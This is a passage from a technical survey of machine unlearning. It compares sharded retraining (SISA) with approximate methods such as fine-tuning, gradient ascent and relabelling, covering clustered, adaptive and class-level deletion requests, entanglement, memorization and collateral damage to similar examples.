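Sharding can still make a clustered deletion more harmful, because it divides the surviving examples among many models. Suppose people withdraw 4,500 of the 5,000 truck examples. A single retrained network would learn from the remaining 500, but each model in a 20-shard ensemble would have only about 25. Voting can't fully compensate if most of the models learned too little about trucks.

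Bourtoule and colleagues confirmed that accuracy falls as each shard has fewer examples per class. In *SAFE*, Dukler, Bowman and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on seven image datasets, training small modules on top of a pretrained network. Average accuracy was 85.0% without sharding, 81.4% with eight SISA shards, 68.5% with 64 and 63.3% with 256. On a dataset of car models, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 7.0% with 256 shards.

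These are averages over all classes, and there is less evidence on minority classes. Sayyed (2026), in *CLUE*, credits Koch and colleagues with drawing attention to SISA's limitations on imbalanced data. Babeș-Bolyai University's *Intelligent techniques Lecture12*, a set of teaching slides, reports a significant drop for under-represented classes in medical images, however the developer slices the data. Neither source gives figures that separate the loss due to sharding from the loss due to the class being rare.

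### Putting likely deletions together

A developer who can predict which examples people will withdraw together can put those examples in the same shard. Suppose one hospital supplied a twentieth of the data, and its records fill one of 20 equal shards. Twenty deletions from that hospital then require retraining one model, instead of an average of 12.8 if its records were spread randomly across the shards. If the hospital withdraws everything, the developer can discard that shard's model without retraining anything. Twenty random deletions from the whole dataset still affect 12.8 shards on average, so this arrangement saves computing time on clustered requests without adding any for random ones.

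Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version of this idea, distribution-aware sharding, on SVHN, using their made-up scenario of three countries with different deletion rates. Their algorithm sorts the examples by probability of deletion and adds them to a shard until the expected number of deletions reaches a set limit, then starts the next shard. This produced 19 shards. By this rule, the 10% of the data from the country with the most frequent requests would fill about nine shards of roughly 1% each, while the largest country's data would fill about seven of roughly 11% each.

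A batch of requests from the first country would therefore require retraining on little more than a tenth of the data, however many people made requests. But a single request from the largest country would require retraining on about 11% of the data, twice as much as with equal shards. Bourtoule and colleagues report that the method reduced the expected amount of retraining. The rule alone doesn't explain this, because it makes all 19 shards equally likely to receive a request. The average request then requires retraining on a nineteenth of the data, the same as with 19 equal shards. The method more clearly helps when requests cluster in the predicted country.

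Accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for uniform sharding. One likely reason is that each model had one vote, so nearly half the votes came from models trained on about 1% of the data each. Bourtoule and colleagues also warn that grouping people likely to withdraw may make predictions less fair.

Grouping by source lowers accuracy somewhat, even when the shards are equal. Dukler and colleagues trained SISA with 64 shards on clip art, sketches, photographs and paintings of the same 126 kinds of object. Accuracy was 69.97% when every shard mixed the four styles and 67.88% when each style had its own 16 shards. Although grouping was about two points less accurate, it let the developer remove all the paintings by dropping 16 models instead of retraining all 64. Yonekura, Ozeki and colleagues (2025) also note in *MobText-SISA* that SISA ensembles do worse when the shards' data differ markedly.

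### A shard that holds one class

Grouping by class hurts accuracy much more than grouping by source. One hospital's records may cover every diagnosis, so a model trained on them can still contribute useful votes. A model trained only on trucks labels every image "truck", and the other models never predict that label because they saw no trucks in training.

Suppose one of 20 shards holds all the trucks and the other 19 hold a mixture of the remaining nine classes. For a picture of a truck, "truck" gets one vote. The other 19 votes are split among nine classes, so at least one of those classes gets three or more, and the ensemble can never recognise a truck. Class-based shards therefore need a different way of combining the models.

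*ARCANE* (Yan, Li and colleagues) gives each class its own shard and trains a one-class classifier on it. Each classifier learns what typical members of its class have in common and measures how far a new input departs from that. The ensemble predicts the class that the input matches most closely. Removing a whole class then only requires discarding its classifier.

On 30 ImageNet classes, ARCANE reached 85.36% accuracy when it used all the data, compared with 82.04% for SISA with ten shards and 89.70% for a single network. Deleting one image took 1/68 as long as full retraining with ARCANE and 1/15 as long with SISA. Yan and colleagues argue that ARCANE also works better when many deletions fall on one class, but their main accuracy tests used random deletions.

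Dukler and colleagues train a separate classifier for each class within a group of shards, using the other classes in the group as counterexamples, so a group doesn't need to contain every class. On a dataset of indoor scenes, moderate grouping by class improved accuracy by more than 15% for the same amount of retraining, because each classifier had more examples of its own class. Too much grouping reduced accuracy, because each classifier was trained with too few other classes for comparison.

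Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, tested class removal. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 among two or three shards, keeping each class in one shard. One version also kept classes together in slices, so that removing a class required retraining only from its slice onwards. The models then tended to forget the classes in earlier slices, so Mahi and colleagues mixed 30% of the earlier images back in, which they call replay. Their final version adds a gating network that selects which shard's model classifies each image.

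| Version | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal | Time to remove a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, fully retrained | 81.67% | 75.78% | 69.9 s |
| Two shards, classes spread over three slices | 67.21% | 59.99% | 18.7 s |
| Two shards, classes grouped in three slices, replay | 66.19% | 61.39% | 16.7 s |
| The same with a gating network | 73.12% | 70.12% | 17.3 s |
| Three shards, three slices, replay and gating | 72.42% | 69.98% | 11.2 s |

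The test set still contained the removed class, so no model could score above 90% afterwards. With two shards and gating, removal was about four times as fast as full retraining, but the resulting model was 5.66 points less accurate. Initial training also took longer, at 95.5 seconds instead of 77.8.

Mahi and colleagues don't retrain the gating network, so the deleted images still influence its weights. They nevertheless call the result exact unlearning, arguing that the network learns only shard numbers, not class labels. But it learned to assign those numbers from images of every class. As evidence, they show that the final model never predicts "dog" after they remove the dogs, but any model with the "dog" output switched off would pass the same test. The versions without a gating network don't have this leftover influence.

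### Requesters who react to the model

SISA's guarantee assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the random choices made during training, including the assignment of examples to shards. A clustered request can meet this condition. For example, if an authors' guild holds its vote to withdraw members' work before anyone sees the model, the decision can't depend on how that work was assigned to shards.

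*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows how the guarantee fails when people react to the published model. Its example is a dataset with exactly two copies of every record, divided at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right label for records in its shard and outputs "don't know" for all others. The majority vote is right only if the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time.

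Now suppose that everyone whose record the ensemble classifies correctly asks for deletion. This removes about 2,000 of 3,000 pairs. The ensemble misclassifies all 1,000 remaining pairs because both copies of each record are in the same shard. Retraining from scratch would assign the copies to new shards, and the new ensemble would classify about 667 of the pairs correctly. The failure occurs because the deletion requests are adaptive, meaning that they depend on the ensemble's predictions. The deleted records need not be similar in any way except in how their copies were assigned to shards.

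Real clusters of deletion requests can also be adaptive. Gupta and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which security researchers publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, and those people then ask for deletion. Because the attack uses the model, who it exposes may depend on the shard assignment.

Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image datasets, with two or six shards and all the models public. Networks tend to be overconfident on their own training images, so the researchers guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of its correct label. They then deleted every image they guessed was in the first half of the shards. After full retraining with new shards, the models from the first half would be less accurate than the others in 50% of trials. With SISA, the percentage was clearly different,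 which showed that the unlearned models did not have the same distribution as retrained ones.

Requesters who know the shard assignment can also force more retraining. If 20 people each choose a different shard, the developer must retrain all 20 shards, compared with an expected 12.8 when requests ignore the assignment.

To repair the guarantee, Gupta and colleagues apply differential privacy to the random choices made in training, not to the training data. They draw each shard independently and publish only the ensemble's predictions, adding randomness to the vote so that no single shard can affect the predictions much. Requests based on those predictions therefore carry little information about the assignment, and the guarantee for non-adaptive requests still holds approximately.

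Each prediction reveals a little more, so the developer needs a privacy budget. If the total budget is (ε, δ) and each prediction uses ε′, the developer must retrain everything with new shards after about

ε² / (8 · ε′² · ln(1/δ))

predictions. With ε = 0.5, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹², that is only 11 predictions.

The resulting guarantee is also weak. For k shards and a very small δ, ignoring constants, the probability of any outcome can be up to e^(ε²k) times its probability under retraining, plus an extra term of e^(−ε²k/2). Reducing the extra term to 1% requires ε²k to be about 9.2, which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of 10,000. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't give useful values in most realistic settings.

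In their experiments, much less noise than the theorems require stopped the attack and reduced accuracy only modestly, but a better attack might still succeed. Methods that draw fresh noise after each request, such as the Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues, avoid the problem because requesters can't base their requests on noise that hasn't been drawn yet. But the proofs for these methods require a convex loss, whereas SISA works with any kind of model.

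## Whole classes and random samples in neural-network experiments

Sharding has to begin before training. A developer who has already trained one ordinary network can only retrain it in full or adjust it with an approximate method. Researchers usually have to run experiments to measure how close an approximate method comes to full retraining. By the usual scores, these methods come closer when they remove a whole class than when they remove a random sample of the same size.

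### How the approximate methods work

Fine-tuning on the retain set relies on catastrophic forgetting, a network's gradual loss of accuracy on data it no longer trains on. One variant adds an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero.

Gradient ascent reverses training by changing the weights to increase the loss on the forget set. Used alone, it often ruins the model, so NegGrad+ combines it with ordinary training on the retain set. In *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning*, Di, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note that ascent has little effect on well-learned examples because their gradients are close to zero. Using an influence-function approximation, they also show that ascent reaches the retrained model only under a restrictive condition, and can otherwise end up further from it than the original model was. To address this, they soften the labels of the deleted examples during ascent,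 by an amount that depends on how many retained examples lie close to each one.

Relabelling trains the model on the forget set with wrong labels, often random ones. SalUn does this while changing only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

Teacher-student methods such as SCRUB train the network to imitate another model's outputs. SCRUB also trains the network's outputs to differ from the original model's on the forget set. BadT uses two teachers, the original model and a network with random weights.

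### The same methods on a class and on a random sample

Khalil and colleagues applied six methods to both kinds of request, using CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 network. Each request deleted a tenth of the training images, either all the trucks or a random sample. One of the two less common methods, NoT, flips the sign of one layer's weights and then fine-tunes. The other, CoUn, is their own. It fine-tunes with an extra term that pulls together two altered versions of the same retained image and pushes different images apart.

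The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, and a second measure based only on the deleted trucks. To calculate it, Khalil and colleagues recorded how often each model labelled those trucks as trucks, automobiles, airplanes or ships, and averaged the four differences from the retrained model. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Average gap, all trucks | Average gap, random 10% | Truck labels, all trucks | Truck labels, random 10% |
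|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.02 | 0.58 | 8.32 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning with L1 penalty | 0.01 | 0.38 | 3.23 | 0.28 |
| SalUn | 0.01 | 0.59 | 2.65 | 0.28 |
| NoT | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.17 | 0.25 |
| CoUn | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Every method forgot the class more easily than the random samples, as measured by the average gap, and Khalil and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is enough for forgetting the class. The methods used between a sixth and a third of the computation of retraining. Random samples can be much harder to forget than they were in the table. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap for fine-tuning after a random 10% deletion was 3.36 with ResNet-18 and 14.78 with a vision transformer.

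But after a whole class is deleted, the average gap depends mostly on retain and test accuracy. The model retrained without trucks has a forget-set error and a membership-attack score of 100%, and all six methods matched both exactly. Fine-tuning's retain and test accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 0.03 and 0.15 points after the truck deletion, and by 0.01 and 0.03 points after the random one. Fine-tuning therefore did no better on the remaining data when it removed the class, and its advantage in class deletion came entirely from the forget set.

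The last two columns reverse the ranking, with all six methods further from the retrained model on the truck labels when they removed the whole class. The clearest case is NegGrad+, which never labelled a truck correctly, as required, but called only 44% of trucks automobiles, compared with 69% for the retrained model. It spread about 23% of trucks over the six classes outside the measure, where the retrained model put less than 5%. The average gap does not reflect these differences because it treats all wrong labels alike.

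The reversal calls for some caution because the retrained model still labels 97% of the randomly deleted trucks correctly, which leaves less room for disagreement, and because the class results cover only trucks, on one dataset and one type of network. Even so, the finding that classes are easier to forget depends partly on a score that can't distinguish between models once their accuracy on the class reaches zero.

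### What retraining does to a random sample

A retrained model never predicts a deleted class, but after a random deletion it should still get most of the deleted examples right. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, make the second point precise. If the forget set is a random sample of f examples, the retrained model's accuracy on it and on new test data satisfy

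Pr(|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2f·t²).

The retrained model never saw the forget set, so a random forget set is another test set. The formula is Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of f independent right-or-wrong results differs from its expected value by at least a given margin. For 1,000 examples and a margin of 0.05, the bound is 2·exp(−5), or about 0.013. For 100 examples and the same margin, the bound is above 1 and gives no information.

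Khalil and colleagues' measurements agree closely with this. After a random 10% deletion, their retrained ResNet-18 models correctly labelled 95.19% of the deleted images and 94.67% of the test images on CIFAR-10. The figures were 75.74% and 75.56% on CIFAR-100, and 63.84% and 63.82% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

The developer can therefore estimate how many deleted images the retrained model would get wrong, but not which ones. On CIFAR-10 the number is about 240 out of 5,000. A method that caused errors on 240 arbitrary images would match the retrained model's average accuracy but still differ from it on most of those images. When a whole class is deleted, the retrained model would get all 5,000 images wrong, so the developer only lacks the wrong label each image should get.

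### When gradient ascent moves the wrong way

The inequality is a problem for methods that keep raising the loss on a random forget set, because the retrained model's loss there is no higher than on test data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested gradient ascent on CIFAR-10, alone and alternating with ordinary training on the retain set. They used KLoM to compare 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones, and reported the 95th-percentile score because an average would hide a few badly handled images.

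They also used structured forget sets. They found the principal components (the main patterns that many examples share) of a matrix of the training examples' effects on predictions, then deleted examples that strongly followed one pattern. On the set from the first component, both methods either barely changed the model or broke it. On a random set, some runs of plain ascent came closer to matching retraining on the deleted images but did significant damage elsewhere. On a set from the second component, some alternating runs improved without breaking the model, but they used about 25% of the computation of retraining to remove 0.2% of the data. One structured set was thus harder to forget than a random set, while the other, which was far smaller than a class, was easier.

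Success on small sets can be misleading. When Mavrothalassitis and colleagues deleted ten random images, some runs of plain gradient ascent seemed to work almost perfectly. But those runs needed the right learning rate and stopping point, which a developer would not know without retrained models for comparison. On MNIST's handwritten digits, a method that does almost nothing appears to succeed, because the original and retrained models differed little on the deleted images even when these made up 10% of the training data.

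A simplified logistic regression shows how ascent can fail. The examples fall into groups that share no features, and each group has its own weight w. Suppose a group has r retained and d deleted examples, the whole dataset has R retained and F deleted ones, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With an exponential loss, the final weights satisfy

- original model: w·e^w = (r + d) / (λ(R + F))
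- retrained model: w·e^w = r / (λR)
- descent and ascent together: w·e^w = (r/R − d/F) / λ

In the last line, ascent subtracts the group's share of the forget set from its share of the retain set. The table applies the formulas to a dataset of 1,000 examples with 100 deletions and λ = 0.01. Each group keeps 90 examples.

| Deleted from the group | Original weight | Retrained weight | Descent and ascent |
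|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 1.75 | falls without limit |

The group that loses ten examples loses exactly its proportional share, as every group does on average under random deletion. Its weight doesn't need to change, but ascent drives it to zero. The group that loses five needs a slightly larger weight, but ascent lowers it from the start, so stopping early only limits the harm. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that ascent moves the model away from the retrained one in cases like these.

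The last row shows the clustered case, where the weight has to fall. Under the same formulas, ascent lowers the weight to the correct value and then past it, so a developer who knew when to stop could get the right answer. In this model, ascent suits a clustered request better than a random one, though it needs a stopping rule for both.

Later fine-tuning can't always repair the damage. In another small example, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used four copies of one training point and deleted two. Ascent on the deleted copies cancelled the influence of the two that remained. The classifier moved to a boundary that misclassified the remaining copies and got stuck there, while retraining would have kept the original boundary. These models are much simpler than real networks, and the researchers say extending the theory to networks with several layers would be difficult.

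### Entanglement

Khalil and colleagues attribute the ease of class removal to low entanglement, citing earlier work. Zhao and colleagues measured entanglement with a score based on the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that its second-to-last layer produces for each image:

ES = (V_R + V_F) / (½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²)).

V_R and V_F are the average squared distances of the retained and deleted examples from their own mean embeddings, μ_R and μ_F. μ is the mean embedding of all training examples. The score is high when both sets are spread out and their means are close together.

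The formula gives no direct way to build a forget set with a chosen score, so Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by distance from μ. They used the 3,000 most distant images as the low-entanglement set and took the medium and high sets from further down the list. On CIFAR-10 the three sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They built three more sets of 3,000 from images with low, medium and high memorization scores. The table gives some of the tug-of-war scores on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. A tug-of-war score of 1 is a perfect match with retraining.

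| Method | Low entanglement | High entanglement | Low memorization | High memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.988 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.760 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.800 | 0.965 | 0.661 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.618 | 0.774 | 0.886 |
| Random relabelling | 0.767 | 0.443 | 0.709 | 0.877 |

Every method did worse on the more entangled set. The pattern was stronger on Tiny ImageNet with the VGG-16 network, where the score for fine-tuning fell from 0.936 to 0.677. On CIFAR-10, relabelling declined the most. After SalUn, the model labelled only 41% of the highly entangled images correctly, compared with 77% for the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forcing a wrong label onto one image also changes the labels the model gives to its close neighbours, some of which are in the retain set.

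Applying this result to whole classes is an inference, though simple geometry supports it. Suppose ten equally large classes have mean embeddings spread evenly around the overall mean at distance 1, and the images lie at an average squared distance of 0.2 from their class mean. Deleting one class then gives a score of about 3, while deleting a random tenth of the data typically gives about 22,000, because the mean of the deleted images almost coincides with the mean of the rest.

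The low-entanglement forget sets of Zhao and colleagues also differ from a whole class in how much they influence the model. Both are well separated from the retained data, but the model retrained without the low-entanglement images still labelled 95% of them correctly. The original model therefore needed little change, and leaving it alone scored 0.944. A class has much more influence to remove, so leaving the model alone after a request to remove one would score zero.

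Their high-entanglement set was also more memorized (an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.08 for the low-entanglement set), so some of the extra difficulty may come from memorization. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, avoided this problem by keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varying the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, then unlearned the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text.

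To separate biology from other topics, they reserved a small part of each layer for it. In some training steps, biology articles could change only that part, and a tenth of the other articles were processed without it. The share of such steps ranged from none to all across the six models, and by three measures, biology became less entangled with other topics as the share grew.

They then compared the models at the same increase in loss on biology. For two of the three unlearning methods, the most entangled models lost about four times as much on the retained text as the least entangled ones. For the third method the factor was 1.3, and the margins of error overlapped. This is stronger evidence that entanglement itself makes unlearning harder, although the special training may have changed other properties of the models. The test measured the damage done for a given amount of forgetting, and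 it used a topic instead of an image class.

### Memorization

The right half of the table shows the effect of memorization. The unchanged model scores 0.988 on the least memorized images, because the retrained model still recognises them. It scores 0.231 on the most memorized images, because the retrained model gets most of them wrong. Scores for fine-tuning and NegGrad+ also fall as memorization increases, but less steeply. Relabelling instead works best on highly memorized images, where the retrained model is usually wrong too.

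Entanglement does not explain this pattern. All three memorization sets were highly entangled, and the most memorized set had the lowest entanglement score (14,737). Memorization must therefore affect difficulty in some other way, probably through the distance between the original model's answers and the retrained model's.

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, report a seemingly opposite result: more memorization makes forgetting easier. They analysed whether a model leaves its original solution or stays near it when unlearning combines descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set. If the two sets curve the loss in similar directions, their updates largely cancel and the model stays near its original solution. Using a two-layer network, they show that these directions are less aligned when the training images contain a weak common signal and strong individual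 noise, which the network has to memorize.

They also tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They added random noise to the images to increase memorization, then unlearned 10% of the training set. After 450 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 2.5 at the lowest noise level, 2.9 at the middle one and 5.6 at the highest. The results varied a lot between runs, and the two lower levels were hard to tell apart.

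The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Chang and Khanna call forgetting easy when the loss on the forget set rises quickly, whether or not the result resembles retraining. Similar retained images do little to keep the loss on a memorized image low, so that loss rises quickly under gradient ascent. The model's behavior on that image also has to change more to match the retrained model's, which is what Zhao and colleagues measured.

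When a whole class is forgotten, both kinds of support are missing. No image of the class remains to help the model predict it correctly, so the loss on the forgotten images should rise easily. Retraining without the class also produces a high loss on these images.

Zhao and colleagues used their findings to design a method for mixed forget sets. They combined 1,000 images each with low, medium and high memorization scores, then unlearned the three groups one after another. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 0.849 when it unlearned all 3,000 images at once and 0.937 when it unlearned the groups in order of memorization. Splitting the images into three random groups lowered the score to 0.712, so the gain came from grouping images with similar memorization scores, not from using smaller groups.

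Using a different method for each group worked better still, reaching 0.965 with nothing done for the least memorized images, fine-tuning for the middle group and SalUn for the most memorized. Memorization scores take a lot of compute to calculate, but the model's average confidence in the correct label during training ranks the images similarly and worked about as well for dividing them into groups.

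This recipe would fail for a whole class because it would leave the model unchanged for the many images with low memorization scores, but the retrained model gets every image in the class wrong, including these.

### Forget sets chosen to be difficult

In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for the forget set of a given size that is hardest to unlearn. Their procedure gives each training example a selection weight, unlearns the selected examples, and then shifts the weights towards examples on which the unlearned model still does well. After about 20 rounds, the examples with the largest weights become the forget set.

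On CIFAR-10, the retrained model made no errors on these sets, whether they contained 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data. On random sets of the same sizes, its error was between 5% and 6%. The membership attack showed the same pattern, classifying almost none of the chosen images as unseen, compared with about 13% of random ones. Deleting the chosen sets did not lower test accuracy, which was slightly higher than after a random deletion. The search had found redundant images that a network can classify correctly without training on them.

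These images are therefore "hardest" in the sense that it is hardest to make the model fail on them. Matching the retrained model was often easier when deleting these images than when deleting a random sample. With 10% of the data deleted, the average gap for fine-tuning fell from 2.00 on random images to 1.37 on the chosen ones. The gap fell from 4.36 to 0.08 for fine-tuning only the last few layers, which barely changes the model, and from 9.91 to 0.82 for SCRUB.

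Relabelling methods were the exception. The gap rose from 1.89 to 24.51 for SalUn and from 4.38 to 24.88 for random relabelling, and two other relabelling methods ended at about 35 and 37. Most of the increase came from the membership attack. The attack classified 96% of the deleted images as unseen after SalUn but none after retraining, so SalUn's high score was far from the target, even though it might look like excellent unlearning.

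A forget set of this kind can be clustered without being a whole class. Fan and colleagues ran the search on celebrity photographs, using a network trained to recognise blond hair. Many of the chosen images showed blond women, who are common in the data, so enough remained to keep the model accurate on that group. When De Min and colleagues deleted most of the images of blond men, who are much rarer, the model's accuracy on blond men fell sharply.

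Comparing results across papers is risky. For SCRUB on a random 10% of CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Fan and colleagues found an average gap of 9.91 with very large variation between runs, while Khalil and colleagues found 0.62. That difference is larger than any difference in average gap that Khalil and colleagues found between the truck and random requests.

### Whether zero accuracy proves removal

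An unlearned model must have zero accuracy on a deleted class to match the retrained model, but it can easily reach zero without removing anything. Switching off the "truck" output would be enough, as with "dog" in the class-removal experiment of Mahi and colleagues, and would leave every layer below unchanged, including whatever the network learned from truck images.

The usual membership attack may add little to the accuracy result. If it relies on the model's confidence in the correct label, disabling the "truck" output is enough to make every truck look unseen. This would explain why all six methods of Khalil and colleagues scored exactly 100% on both measures. An attack that ignored the "truck" output and used the remaining scores could reveal more.

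Comparing the wrong labels is a better test and takes little extra compute once a retrained model is available. It revealed a difference between NegGrad+ and retraining, even though both had scored 100%. But it can only show that a model differs from the retrained one, not that the two match. Fine-tuning and CoUn came within about a point of the retrained model's label frequencies, but they could still label individual images differently. KLoM would detect some of those differences if it used the margins between the remaining classes, but it requires training many models.

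Khalil and colleagues also compared embeddings in two-dimensional plots. After trucks were removed, the plots for fine-tuning and CoUn resembled the plot for the retrained model, with the deleted trucks lying among automobiles and other similar classes. This is evidence against the simplest kind of failure, in which the network keeps a separate cluster for trucks and only the final label changes. The evidence is weak because a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in an embedding.

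A stricter check would be to freeze the network and train a new linear classifier on its embeddings to separate trucks from everything else. Training the same classifier on the retrained model's embeddings gives a baseline. Accuracy could be high even there, because a network trained without trucks still learns about wheels, windows and roads from automobiles, and those features help to identify trucks. Only accuracy above the baseline would suggest that information from the deleted images remains.

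## Damage to similar examples that should have been kept

An approximate method can also damage examples that nobody asked to delete, especially those that resemble the forget set. Retraining can change the model's answers on these examples too, so *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) counts as damage only the loss of accuracy that retraining would have kept. It shows that this damage concentrates near the forget set in both simple models and image classifiers.

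### How an update reaches its neighbours

Suppose a linear regression predicts w·x for an input x, and someone asks to delete one example, x_f. Every step of gradient ascent on that example moves the weights along x_f, so the prediction for another example x_q changes in proportion to x_q·x_f. After T steps with learning rate η, the expected squared error on a retained example exceeds the retrained model's by about

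(x_q·x_f)² · c · σ², where c = [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1) / ‖x_f‖²]²

and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The approximation improves as the dataset grows. Since c is the same for every retained example, the differences in damage come from the squared inner product.

Suppose the deleted example is (1, 0) and two retained examples are (0.96, 0.28), which is close to it, and (0.28, 0.96), which is not. With η = 0.05 and ten steps, c is 2.54, and the expected squared error rises by 2.34σ² on the near example and 0.20σ² on the far one. A retrained model's error would be about σ² on either example, so the near example's error more than triples while the far one's grows by a fifth. After 20 steps, the increases are 30σ² and 2.6σ².

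For random relabelling, Dolgova and Stich analyse logistic regression with any number of deleted examples. They assume that the original and retrained models give the same log-odds on every retained example, which is possible when there are at least as many features as training examples. Without a penalty on large weights, relabelling changes the log-odds of a retained example x_q by

Σ_{i in F} a_i · (change in the log-odds of deleted example i).

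The coefficients a_i bring Σ a_i·x_i as close as possible to x_q. That sum is the projection of x_q onto the span of the forget set, which is the set of all linear combinations of the deleted examples. A retained example at right angles to the span doesn't change.

Suppose a model has weights (4, 3) on the same three points. Training it on the deleted example with a new random label at each step moves that example's predicted probability towards 50%, or log-odds of zero. These updates can only change the first weight, so the probability reaches 50% when the weights are (0, 3). The near example's probability falls from 99% to 70%, and the far one's from 98% to 95%. A model retrained without the deleted example would also have weights (4, 3) if it gave the two retained examples their original probabilities.

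When the forget set is a cluster, unlearning mostly damages one group of retained examples. A random forget set also has similar examples in the retained data, but they are scattered over every class.

### Why fine-tuning repairs only part of the damage

Many methods also train on the retain set, which should undo some of this damage. Dolgova and Stich prove that in their logistic model, relabelling combined with training on the full retain set eventually matches the retrained model on every retained training example, provided the penalty on large weights is vanishingly small. The match doesn't extend to new examples, because only the random labels determine the weights in directions that the retain set doesn't cover.

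Suppose the only retained example is (0.6, 0.8), with log-odds of 4, and the deleted example is again (1, 0). Retraining finds the smallest weights that fit the retained example, which are (2.4, 3.2). Relabelling with fine-tuning must also give the deleted example log-odds of zero, which gives weights of (0, 5). Both models give the retained example a probability of 98%. For a new example at (0.96, 0.28), close to the deleted one, the retrained model gives 96% and the unlearned model gives 80%.

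Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, found a similar difference between retained and new images after a random deletion. They removed 5,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, reset the 30% of a network's weights that mattered most for the deleted images, and retrained only those weights on the retain set. For each deleted image, they also found the most similar retained image of the same class. Accuracy on these neighbours was 0.31 points below that of a model retrained from scratch, compared with 0.49 points below on the whole retain set and 2.58 points below on test images.

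The researchers suggest that the neighbours recovered easily because many similar images surrounded them. Choosing weights that mattered more for the forget set than for the retain set cut the test shortfall to 0.64 points. The researchers didn't sort the test images by similarity to the deleted images, so the experiment can't show whether the remaining damage was concentrated among the most similar ones.

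### The couches that stay

Dolgova and Stich first tested the effect on networks by deleting the digit 9 from MNIST. They applied gradient ascent or random relabelling to the 9s alone and averaged over ten runs. The closer another digit was to 9 in the network's internal representation, the more accuracy the network lost on that digit relative to retraining. Retraining can instead raise accuracy on similar digits, as it did for 9s in the experiment that removed most of the 4s.

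They then tested partial-class deletion with a ResNet-56 network on CIFAR-100, deleting 50% or 90% of the 500 training images of couches. Influence unlearning makes a single update based on influence functions, and AMUN trains on deleted images altered slightly to change the model's answer. The table gives averages over five runs. The average gap is in percentage points, and the other columns give accuracy on couches.

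| Method | Average gap, 50% deleted | Retained couches | Deleted couches | Average gap, 90% deleted | Retained couches | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 99.7% | 47.4% | 0 | 98.8% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.2 | 95.2% | 79.0% | 24.7 | 92.0% | 60.2% |
| Random relabelling | 12.2 | 88.2% | 73.2% | 10.7 | 68.0% | 46.4% |
| SalUn | 10.6 | 81.2% | 67.2% | 9.4 | 58.8% | 40.0% |
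| AMUN | 13.0 | 87.0% | 67.4% | 9.2 | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.7 | 66.6% | 68.6% | 7.6 | 32.4% | 24.8% |
| Influence unlearning | 6.6 | 74.6% | 70.6% | 2.9 | 17.6% | 19.2% |

When half the couches were deleted, the retrained model was 52 points more accurate on the retained couches than on the deleted ones. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the two groups was within two points. Gradient ascent made the network worse at recognising couches in general, with 31.0% accuracy on test couches, compared with 49.6% after retraining.

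The average gap can hide this damage. With 90% of the couches deleted, influence unlearning has the lowest gap in the table apart from retraining, yet its accuracy on the retained couches is 81 points too low. Only 50 of the 49,550 retained images are couches, so this loss lowers retain accuracy by 0.08 points and adds about 0.02 to the average gap.

Dolgova and Stich also grouped all the images by their similarity to the deleted couch images. For most methods, the gap between the unlearned model and the retrained model was largest for the most similar images, in both the retain set and the test set.

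The couch results don't show the difference between retained and new examples that the theorem predicts. After the 50% deletion, random relabelling was 11 points below retraining on retained couches but within a point of it on test couches. Random relabelling took about as long as fine-tuning, so it probably trained on the retain set as well, but 20 passes over the data may be too few to reach the theorem's end point. The researchers also tuned the settings for the lowest accuracy on the deleted couches while keeping retain accuracy above certain minimums, so gentler settings might have done less damage and removed less.

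### Why half a class is harder than a whole one

When a request covers a whole class, the developer knows that accuracy on that class should fall to zero, and the class has no remaining examples that unlearning could damage. Accuracy on similar classes can still drop, as in the MNIST experiment. Disabling the "couch" output would produce the right accuracy after a whole-class deletion, but after a partial deletion it would make the model misclassify every remaining couch.

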